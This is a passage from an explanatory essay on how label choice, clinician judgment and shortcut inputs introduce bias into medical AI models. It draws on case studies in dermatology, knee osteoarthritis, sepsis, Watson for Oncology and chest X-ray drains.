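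His proposed remedy is for developers to state exactly what an algorithm predicts and for evaluators to check its accuracy on independent data, both overall and in protected groups, without anyone having to inspect how it works. This would stop a company from selling a cost predictor as a measure of need. But an accurately described cost predictor would pass, as the audited algorithm very nearly did when the researchers tested it on cost. The hospital would still have to recognise that cost was the wrong thing to predict, and an informed clinician might help with that.

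By the end of 2025, buyers still often lacked the evidence they needed. Obermeyer's testimony to a House committee, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025), cited reviews which found that many AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration came with limited information on calibration or bias. He urged the agency to test AI on new data from a representative population. He has an interest, as the co-founder of a company that evaluates medical algorithms, but he disclosed it in the testimony, and other researchers conducted the reviews.

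In January 2026, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, called for equity audits of healthcare AI and for communities to have a veto, as Digital Health Insights reported in *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026). Involving clinicians doesn't give patients' communities a say in what a model is for, but a veto would.

### Choosing the label together

To influence the label, clinicians need to see the effects of different choices before the team commits to one. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes software for this purpose. A data scientist writes short, readable definitions of which patients the model covers, when it makes a prediction, which inputs it uses and what it predicts. Tempo then trains a rough version of the model and lists groups of patients for whom it behaves unusually. It also warns the team if a few inputs predict the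 outcome almost as well as the full set, which may mean that the model adds little to what clinicians already know.

The researchers tried Tempo in two medical projects. One used the records of about 14,000 intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first model predicted whether a patient would receive vasopressors, drugs for severe cases, in the next eight hours. A data analyst noticed that the patients it flagged most often were already taking them, so the prediction was not very useful. The analyst excluded anyone who had received the drugs in the previous eight hours, and a colleague then limited the model to patients who had never had them.

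The clinician on the project saw the model only after these changes. The clinician thought most of the patterns made medical sense, but doubted that a history of gout would persuade anyone to start vasopressors. The clinician also suggested other times to assess patients. The changes to the model itself came from data specialists. The label recorded what doctors had done, which may differ from what patients needed.

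In the other project, pharmacists had more influence. A university team used records from 7,537 people to try to predict which patients receiving care at home would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The first model had an AUROC of 58.5%. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 50% is no better than chance.

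Tempo's warning showed that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was enough to make the prediction. A pharmacy expert was not surprised and suggested looking for preventable causes, such as patients not taking their medicines. The team tried a model for kidney patients alone, but with only 1,849 of them, its AUROC fell to 51%. A clinical pharmacist then asked what staff would do with the prediction, because insurers often determine where patients go after leaving hospital. The team proposed comparing patients who went home with those who went to a nursing facility, but had no workable model when the study ended.

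The pharmacists' feedback therefore changed the project's direction within two meetings of about half an hour each, which is better than hearing the same objections after launch. Yet both experts accepted 30-day readmission as a useful target because hospitals want to avoid the expense. Readmission has a weakness similar to that of cost, because a patient who becomes seriously ill but can't get to hospital, or avoids going, counts as a success. The published account does not mention anyone raising this problem, so even a process designed to question the target may not examine how it affects underserved patients.

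Sivaraman and colleagues did not report error rates by race, sex or any other social group. A statistician on the sepsis project used Tempo to look for groups with high error, but the researchers did not measure whether the clinicians' suggestions made the model fairer. They also had no comparison team working without clinicians, and they did most of the initial data preparation and modelling themselves. The projects support the researchers' claim that Tempo helps teams find problems sooner.

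Comparing error rates across subgroups would not have exposed the biased label either, if the cost algorithm's developers had counted errors against that same label. They needed a separate measure of health, such as blood pressure or the number of active illnesses.

A development team could run that check when it chooses a label. Clinicians would propose several outcomes and explain how each might miss illness in particular patients. Data scientists would train a model on each outcome and test every model against all the outcomes, separately for each group, much as the audit team did with its three labels.

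## Clinicians' judgments as training labels

For many medical tasks, the training labels have to come from clinicians. A radiologist grades the damage in a knee X-ray, or a dermatologist decides from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. Developers call these judgments the ground truth and usually test the trained model against more of them.

When clinicians' judgments are the labels, a model's test score measures how often it agrees with the clinicians. If dermatologists overlook a certain cancer on dark skin, a model that also overlooks it will be scored as correct.

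### What more raters can and can't fix

Because clinicians disagree, developers often ask several of them to label each case and take the average. Suppose that rater *i* gives a patient the label

*L*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is the true severity, *b* is a bias that all the raters share about the patient's group, and *e*ᵢ is random error. The errors average zero, have a standard deviation of *s*, and are independent from one rater to the next.

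The average of *n* labels is *T* + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*. The sum of *n* independent errors has a variance of *ns*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the average error has a variance of *s*²/*n* and a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. The bias *b* is the same in every label, so averaging does not reduce it.

The table shows this calculation for a patient whose true severity is 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, with *b* = −0.5 and *s* = 1. The values in the last column hold if the errors follow a bell curve.

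| Raters | Bias | Noise (*s*/√*n*) | Typical total error, √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*) | Range of 95% of average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 3.5 to 7.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 5.1 to 5.9 |

Going from one rater to 25 halves the typical error, but the range then no longer includes the true score of 6. The panel is very consistent but wrong, so close agreement between experts is weak evidence that their labels are right.

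Training on a large dataset has much the same effect as adding raters. A model trained on thousands of patients, with one label each, predicts roughly the average label for patients with similar data, so most of the random error cancels out but the bias that raters share remains. Leaving race out of the inputs may not keep the model from learning this bias. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that models can pick up demographic information from other data.

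Majority votes on yes-or-no questions can even widen a gap in detection between patient groups, because voting strengthens whichever answer most raters would give, even when most of them would miss the disease. If each rater has a probability *p* of spotting a cancer, a majority of three independent raters spots it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Suppose each dermatologist spots 70% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. A panel of three will spot 78% and 35%, and a panel of 25 about 98% and 15%.

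### Disagreement among intensive care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines how disagreement between experts affects the models trained on their labels. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 intensive care cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

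The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive care database. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.26. Agreement was lower for the patients who left alive (0.17) than for those who died (0.27).

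Some of this disagreement came from stable differences in judgment rather than slips. One consultant put two of the 60 cases in the middle category, while another put 22 there. Models could still reproduce both consultants' ratings fairly well. Having the same consultant label more cases would not remove a personal habit like this, but adding consultants would reduce its influence on the labels.

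A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants performed poorly, scoring 0.25 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and missed cases. When the researchers counted only the votes of consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.44. They recommend checking how learnable each expert's labels are before seeking a consensus.

That advice may not carry over to other tasks. Every test record counted as an A or an E, and a majority vote on a five-point scale may favour the middle, so the test may have been unusually hard on consensus labels. The training set was also small, with few cases rated E, and most of the models performed badly. If a consultant always underrates illness in one group of patients, their labels could still easily pass a test of learnability because they are consistent. Sylolypavan and colleagues did not report errors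 by race or sex, so their results are about noise rather than harmful bias.

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) cites the Glasgow study as proof that humans must correct labels. It lists expert consensus as one way to do so, although plain consensus did badly in that study. Large panels are also hard to assemble. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (2026) used five doctors to label 300 notes and describes recruitment as very challenging because of clinicians' workload.

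Many projects use adjudication, in which another expert settles the cases where raters disagree. This helps when the disagreement comes from a slip or vague instructions, and it helps most when the adjudicator has information the raters didn't, such as a biopsy result or the patient's later outcome.

Having an adjudicator settle disagreements between raters doesn't help when the raters agree on the wrong answer, because the adjudicator never sees the case. If two raters each miss 40% of the cancers in a patient group and their mistakes are independent, 16% of the cancers will be missed by both and never go to adjudication. If the raters trained on the same textbooks and miss the same cancers, that share rises to 40%.

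### Dermatologists and dark skin

Measuring a shared bias requires a separate source of truth. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) used biopsies in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a laboratory diagnosis. Within this set, they matched 208 images of light skin with 207 of dark skin by diagnosis and by patients' age and sex.

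Three dermatologists with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience judged from photographs alone whether each lesion was malignant. Their majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. The two groups had only 49 and 48 cancers, so the gap amounts to about six extra missed cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues report the gap as statistically significant, but chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size. The gap was wider for common diseases, at 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin, and is harder to attribute to chance.

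The dermatologists gave the photographs of light and dark skin similar ratings for quality. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that redness may be harder to capture on dark skin and that teaching materials show too little dark skin. They make no claim about how well dermatologists diagnose in the clinic, where they can examine the patient and order tests. But many developers have trained skin cancer models on labels that dermatologists assigned by looking at a photograph.

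Three existing AI models did worse than the dermatologists. DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. The researchers then trained DeepDerm further on their own images, which raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72 for light skin and from 0.50 to 0.74 for dark skin. With the same training, the AUROC of a third model, HAM 10000, rose from 0.72 to 0.74 for light skin and from 0.57 to 0.77 for dark skin. The extra training closed the gap by improving performance for both groups, with larger gains for dark skin.

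The new images had both biopsy labels and a wider range of skin tones, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But better labels alone were apparently not enough to make performance equal across skin tones. HAM 10000 was originally trained on data that had biopsy results for every cancer but came mostly from white patients. Before the extra training, it had the highest AUROC of the three but still did much worse on dark skin.

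The labels dermatologists supplied as raters were less accurate for dark skin, but dermatologists on the research team also reviewed the pathology reports and built the dataset used to correct the models. This is one of the clearer cases of embedded clinicians helping to reduce subgroup error, which they did by replacing clinical impressions with biopsy results.

The problem persists in newer tools. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that the average AUROC of such tools was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Grouping patients by skin tone also depends on clinical judgment. Researchers usually group them by Fitzpatrick skin type, which dermatologists assigned in the Stanford study. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports doubts about whether that scale is valid or repeatable enough for this purpose.

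### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

For some conditions, the patient can supply the label. Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in the 1950s in a white British population. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale misses.

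Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone. The label for each X-ray was a score from 0 to 100, calculated from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, with lower scores meaning more pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) examines the study in detail.

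The data came from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They contributed 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

Radiologists' work still played a part in training. To steer the network towards medically meaningful features, the researchers also made it predict 19 things that radiologists had scored, including the usual grade. Training minimised

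(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + *λ* Σⱼ (*C*ⱼ − *Ĉ*ⱼ)²

where *Y* is the patient's pain score, *C*ⱼ is the radiologists' score for feature *j*, the hats mark the network's predictions, and *λ* sets how much the radiologists' scores count. Pain was the main target, and the researchers chose the final settings by how well the network predicted it.

They then compared people with the same severity score and measured how much of each gap in pain remained. The racial gap was 10.6 points before this adjustment. It was 9.7 points between people with the same grade from a radiologist, but only 6.1 points between people with the same score from the network.

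| Gap in reported pain | Size in points | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

To test whether the mix of patients mattered, the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data and compared the result with networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, and those trained on diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much. The new label appears to have helped by itself, and it helped more when the patients who supplied it were diverse.

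The difference here came from patients with knee pain, who supplied the information the scale left out. Adding more radiologists would not have helped, because radiologists who apply the scale correctly will agree with one another and all miss the same things. Hiding the patient's race from them would not help either, since the bias is in the scale. The team did include a physician, Obermeyer, who also led the audit of the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, and medical knowledge may well have prompted the team to question the scale.

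The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with severe pain and severe disease. Replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, while the total number of knees classed as severely diseased stayed the same. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether the extra operations would have relieved pain.

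### Objections to pain as a label

Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist on the team, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee". Grote and Keeling object that the study assumes this without giving a causal explanation. Nobody knows which features the network used, and an X-ray may contain traces of a person's weight, work or past injuries, which can affect pain in other ways.

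The network's score remained strongly related to pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and again after they adjusted for age, body mass index, past knee injury, smoking and recruitment site. These checks make it unlikely that the score was only a proxy for race or poverty, but they don't identify a cause. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained unexplained, so some of the pain may come from outside the knee.

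Pain is also subjective, and people with the same damage may report it differently. If one group tends to play down its pain, a model trained on those reports will underestimate that group's need. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. That is enough to study differences between groups, but not to predict an individual patient's knee pain.

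Grote and Keeling also consider whether such a model might work better for disadvantaged patients than for others, though they acknowledge this is speculative. They would accept such a difference if the doctor's final decisions were fair. In the original study, the network's score predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did in every race, income and education group, so no group was worse served by that measure.

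Later studies have left the main question open. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained models on more than 50,000 X-rays to predict pain, other symptoms and difficulty with daily activities. But their data also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so their study isn't the independent check that Pierson and colleagues called for.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used different patients, 20,030 people with knee osteoarthritis from a large US health system. It sorted them into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had far more pain than its X-rays would suggest, and 54% of its members were Black, compared with 29% of the group with the most damage visible on X-ray. This confirms that the mismatch between pain and grade is common, but not that the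 X-rays contain the explanation. A deep-learning model assigned the Kellgren–Lawrence grades in this dataset, so any blind spot in the scale had already passed from radiologists into software and then into new research.

### Watson for Oncology and one hospital's opinions

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and clinicians shaped it more than almost any other medical AI product. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it. The hospital called itself "Watson Oncology's teacher" in a passage quoted on the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2017), and IBM also said in a blog post that the training took place there.

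*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the news site STAT that also appeared in Scientific American, reported that the product's recommendations came entirely from the hospital's doctors. The software searched the medical literature only to find studies that supported advice the doctors had already given it. Its training did not account for whether patients lived or died.

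Reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the software for bladder cancer. The doctors had no trial to guide them when they decided what it should recommend for cancer that had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, said the hospital relied on evidence where it existed and on its own experience elsewhere. He called the result "a very unapologetic bias". The head of IBM's health division denied any bias, citing the amount of data in the system. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

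Doctors abroad complained that Watson's advice favoured American patients and methods. In an unpublished Danish study, Watson agreed with local doctors in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson from five countries and found agreement rates from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced cancers and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

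Local circumstances explain some of the difference. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which Watson matched doctors' choices for 79% of breast cancers and 97% of lung cancers, and cost was the main reason for disagreement. In Thailand, disagreement was often due to regional guidelines. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found agreement in 121 of 165 cases of advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital.

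Watson's advice therefore reflected one hospital's preferences, though these often matched what doctors elsewhere would do. The hospital's preferences probably mattered most where the evidence was thin. Agreement rates can't show whether Watson or the local doctors were right when they differed, and these studies did not follow patients to find out. The studies do show how an expert's reasonable choice for patients in New York can be poor advice for patients whose hospital can't offer the recommended drug.

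*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) says that in 2018 STAT obtained internal documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". No patients were harmed. IBM replied that it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines (Advisory Board, 2018). According to Wu and colleagues, Watson's knowledge came mainly from American national guidelines and the New York hospital's expertise, so later versions may have depended less on one group of doctors, though they still depended on American practice.

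### When no better label exists

Seidman defended his hospital's experience as "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". That argument is fair for many tasks. No trial covers every treatment choice in late-stage cancer, and no blood test measures how ill an intensive care patient is overall. Without clinicians' judgments, developers would often have nothing to train on in these cases.

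Labels that look more objective also depend on clinicians, because clinicians decide who gets tested. The share of a group with a recorded diagnosis is *r* × *t* × *d*, where *r* is the true rate of disease, *t* is the share of ill patients whom clinicians test, and *d* is the share of those tested patients whose disease the test detects. Even with a perfect test, where *d* is 1, the recorded share still depends on *t*.

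In the earlier hospital example, doctors test group B less often, although 100 of every 1,000 patients in each group are ill. If the illness is skin cancer and the test is a biopsy, developers can handle the records of patients who never had a biopsy in two ways.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 400 | 150 |
| Cancers found | 90 | 60 |
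| Cancer rate if developers count everyone else as healthy | 9% | 6% |
| Cancer rate if developers use only patients with a biopsy | 22.5% | 40% |

Counting untested patients as healthy makes group B seem to be at lower risk, as before. Leaving them out makes group B seem to be at much higher risk, because doctors sent only its most suspicious cases for testing. Unequal testing can therefore bias a model in either direction, even though every biopsy result in the table is correct.

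The Stanford skin images have a version of this problem because they include only lesions that a clinician thought worth a biopsy. They therefore contain many ambiguous cases and few obviously harmless ones. Cancers on dark skin that nobody suspected are missing, so the dermatologists' real gap in sensitivity could be wider than the measured one.

Treatment is an even less neutral label. In the study by Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 55% of the patients with unexplained pain had a knee replacement, compared with 85% of those with the most visible damage. After adjustment for X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and race, the patients with unexplained pain were also slower to have one. A model that used surgery as its label would learn to rate these patients as needing less help, when surgeons may just have been less willing to operate on them.

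Patients' own reports avoid this only if someone asks every patient. The Osteoarthritis Initiative did so as part of its research plan. In the health system's records, 13,523 of the 33,553 people had no knee pain score from around the time of their X-ray, so the researchers had to leave them out when forming the groups.

Embedded clinicians often know which patients never get the test, which is useful even if the clinicians' own labels are wrong. With that knowledge, a team can collect labels from a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor suspects disease. This is easy with a questionnaire and usually possible with a blood test. Doctors wouldn't biopsy every harmless-looking mole, but a year or two later the team could re-examine a sample of the patients who weren't biopsied and count the cancers that doctors had missed.

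## Choosing inputs: shortcuts, missing data and race corrections

Some inputs make a model less reliable because they predict the label for reasons unrelated to the disease. Clinicians often know those reasons because they insert the tubes, order the tests and write the notes that end up in the data, so their knowledge should be especially useful when a team chooses inputs. But clinicians also put race into the standard formula for kidney function, which delayed some Black patients' access to a transplant.

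### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a model can score well by detecting the tube. Such a model will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

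*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* tests whether a clinician's warning about this shortcut leads to a better model. The clinician gave instructions to an AI coding agent, which wrote and ran the training code. The 86,524 X-rays available for development had no drain labels, so the agent proposed using a small public dataset with drain labels to train a second model to detect drains. The clinician agreed. In its own test set, the detector found every drain and classified 97.1% of images correctly. The agent then used it to label the main dataset.

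With these labels, the agent balanced the training images across the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, so that a drain was a weaker clue to a collapsed lung. It also used adversarial training, in which one part of the network is trained to detect the drain from features extracted by the rest, and the rest is trained to make that detection fail. To limit overconfidence, it used two more general techniques, blending pairs of training images and making the labels slightly less certain than a plain yes or no.

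The researchers compared the result with a model built without the debiasing that the clinician had asked for.

| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on drains (partial correlation) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases attributed to the lack of a drain | 84% | 32% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR images | 0.817 | 0.861 |
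| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR images | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, images from Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had no influence, about 16% of the false alarms would be on images with a drain, and the guided model came close to that figure. It also depended less on drains than CLEAR, a chest X-ray model known for resisting shortcuts, and its AUROC on images without drains was similar to CLEAR's. Its advantage over MedSigLIP, a general medical image model, was larger. CLEAR and MedSigLIP differ from the guided model in many ways, so the unguided version is the better comparison.

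At its default threshold, the guided model still found only 68% of collapsed lungs on images without drains. The detector also labeled the drains in the outside test images, so its mistakes could affect both training and testing.

It is also unclear how much the project needed a clinician. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) mentions chest drains as a shortcut that earlier researchers had found by inspecting data. A developer who knew that work could have made the same request.

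The researchers did not report errors by race, sex or age, so we can't tell whether the unguided model missed more collapsed lungs in some of these groups than in others. Removing the shortcut would narrow such a gap only if patients in one group were less likely to have chest drains. Suppose the unguided model finds 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 50% in those without. If 60% of affected patients in group A and 30% in group B have a drain, the model will find 74% of cases in group A and 62% in group B. A model that ignored drains would not have this gap.

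### Shortcuts in clinical notes

Shortcuts in clinical notes are harder to see. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), two hospital teams used an AI agent to help build models from notes. The agent proposed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had lost consciousness, answered them from each patient's notes, and kept the ones that best predicted the outcome. After each round, the teams reviewed the results and changed the agent's instructions or the data.

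A team of one paediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists wanted to predict which children had a brain injury after a blow to the head. A good prediction would help doctors decide who needs a CT scan, which exposes a child to radiation. The team started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not, from two campuses of the same children's hospital.

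The first model had an AUROC of 0.92, but two of its five questions worried the team. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for how conscious a patient is, so the model used the mention of the scale rather than the child's score. The other was about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover from the CT scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. An adult sepsis tool reportedly had a similar flaw, because it relied on antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

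The team found that half of the children with recorded bleeding had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. Others had scan results in notes meant to predate the scan. Removing these children left 304 with a brain injury, and the first model's AUROC fell to 0.88 on the cleaned data. This is a more realistic estimate of the model's performance on children who have just arrived.

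In the second round, the clinical team noticed that the model assigned higher risk to patients with a normal coma score, which made no clinical sense. The data scientists responded by accepting a question only if its effect went in the direction that the language model, rather than the clinicians, predicted from medical knowledge. The AUROC stayed at 0.90.

The team's next check, the closest to a test of bias, compared the model's results by campus. The AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied a third as many patients. Losing consciousness was a strong predictor at Oakland but not at Mission Bay, which made sense to the team because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more serious cases. After they retrained the model with equal weight on each campus, the AUROC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland.

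The model therefore improved for the patients it had served worse, without getting worse for the others. However, Mission Bay supplied only about a quarter of the children, so chance may account for some of the change. Splitting results by hospital and reweighting them are standard statistical steps that don't require a doctor. The doctor's knowledge was more useful for explaining the gap. Feng and colleagues did not report results by race or sex, and the hospital that the model served worse was not Oakland, a safety-net hospital that mainly treats disadvantaged patients and takes people whether or not they can pay.

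The second team, which included an anaesthesiologist, predicted kidney injury after general surgery. The agent's first model used only patient characteristics and had an AUROC of 0.60. The team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more, and the anaesthesiologist suggested further risk factors. The AUROC rose to 0.70 in the second round, then to 0.73 in the third, after the team asked for more precise questions and added medications. On patients from a later period, the AUROC was 0.61 in the first round, 0.77 in the second and 0.76 in the third.

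To imitate a single consultation with an expert, the researchers asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, to list risk factors for each condition. Models built from its lists had AUROCs of 0.85 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury, compared with 0.91 and 0.73 for the teams' final models. This suggests that repeated review works better than a single list, although an AI tool's list may differ from a doctor's. The teams spent only one to two hours on each round.

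### Building clinicians' expectations into a model

Clinicians can also specify how an input should affect a prediction. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, with the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their models used 23 inputs to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment. When trained on the data alone, the models sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer, even when all other inputs were the same.

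The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each input should affect survival. They kept the inputs on which a majority agreed and discussed them with the project's main clinical collaborator. The result was a list of nine inputs that should only ever lower survival, including age, cancer stage and the level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. If *x* and *x*′ describe two men who are identical except that *x*′ has a higher value for one of these inputs, the constrained model *f* must satisfy

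*f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the predicted chance of survival.

With the full training data, both the constrained and unconstrained models had an AUROC of 0.77. The constraints improved accuracy only when the researchers trained on 100 or 200 patients, too few to show the patterns clearly. With larger training sets, clinicians' knowledge only made the model's behaviour more sensible.

Vallon and colleagues then reversed all nine constraints, so that the model had to predict better survival for older men and more advanced cancers. It did significantly worse at every training set size they tried. The original constraints were therefore harmless because the clinicians were broadly right, not because the model would do well under any constraints. But reversing all nine is an extreme test. A mistaken belief about one input in one small group of patients might hardly change the overall AUROC,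 so this test can't rule out the kind of error that causes bias.

Another test of clinical judgment was less encouraging. Six clinicians each looked at charts for 36 patients showing which inputs had most influenced the constrained and unconstrained models, without knowing which model was which. They chose the constrained model in 47.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' charts differed more, with the odds rising by about 34% for each extra unit on the researchers' measure of difference.

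Vallon and colleagues take that trend as early evidence that clinicians can recognise a better-aligned model. Overall, though, clinicians could state a sensible rule in a survey but couldn't reliably pick out the model that followed it by looking at individual patients. This is a reason to ask clinicians for their expectations before training instead of relying on them to spot a problem afterwards.

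The study reports no error rates by race or income, and the researchers leave the effect on subgroups to future work. The inputs included race, Hispanic origin and insurance status, but none of the nine constraints applied to those three.

### A delay that the team did not notice

In 2019, Mark Sendak, a data scientist at Duke University, and Emily Sterrett, a paediatric emergency physician there, started work on a model for childhood sepsis. They spent years trying to keep bias out of it but missed a possible source. Tradeoffs (2023), a US health policy news organisation, followed the project. Sendak and Sterrett had read the audit of the cost algorithm, so they avoided billing records and spent a month defining sepsis from vital signs and laboratory tests. For the first 18 months, they checked after every change that the model found sepsis equally well in children of different races and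 ethnicities.

In late 2022, Ganga Moorthy, a doctor from outside the project, showed the team her research, which found that Duke's doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for white children. According to Tradeoffs, the delay might be one to two hours. Moorthy thought that doctors might be taking illness in white children more seriously, or that families might be waiting for interpreters.

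Such a delay could affect the model because sepsis appears in the records only after someone has done the tests. Suppose two equally ill children arrive at noon. Doctors test one straight away, and the record shows sepsis from 1 p.m. The other waits two hours longer, and the record shows it from 3 p.m. At 2 p.m., the training data would label the first child as having sepsis and the second as not having it. If Hispanic children are often the ones who wait, a model could learn that they develop sepsis more slowly. It would also have less data on them because of the missing blood results.

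Sendak said he was angry with himself for missing this. The team's earlier checks were of limited use because they compared the model's answers with the same records. Having a paediatric emergency doctor on the team for three years hadn't exposed the delay either. Like the spending gap behind the cost algorithm, the delay is hard for a doctor to see when treating one patient at a time. Moorthy's contribution depended as much on her research as on her medical training.

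Tradeoffs reported that, after weeks of further tests, the team concluded that the model predicted sepsis equally quickly for all patients. Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to learn the delay. In this case, then, clinicians identified a plausible bias but did not remove one.

Even the reassuring result depends on how the team timed the alarms. If they measured how long before the recorded onset the model raised an alarm, recording the onset late could hide a delay. In the example above, an alarm one hour before the recorded onset would come at noon for the first child and at 2 p.m. for the second. Measuring from the child's arrival or first abnormal vital sign would avoid this problem.

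Sendak planned to add anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members to the team. That may help the team find causes such as interpreter delays, which a family is likely to notice. Few hospitals were looking for these problems at the time. When the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centres, only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms.

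### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the type of camera, it calculates two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. Drenkow and colleagues base it on mutual information,

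MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

where *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute, and *H* measures uncertainty. If knowing the attribute makes the label no easier to guess, utility is zero. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image, text or other data. An attribute with high scores on both is a likely shortcut, because it would help a model guess the label and the model can find it.

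For images, G-AUDIT measures how detectable an attribute is separately among patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, an attribute that is more common in people with cancer might look detectable only because the cancer is detectable.

The researchers tested it on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
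| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

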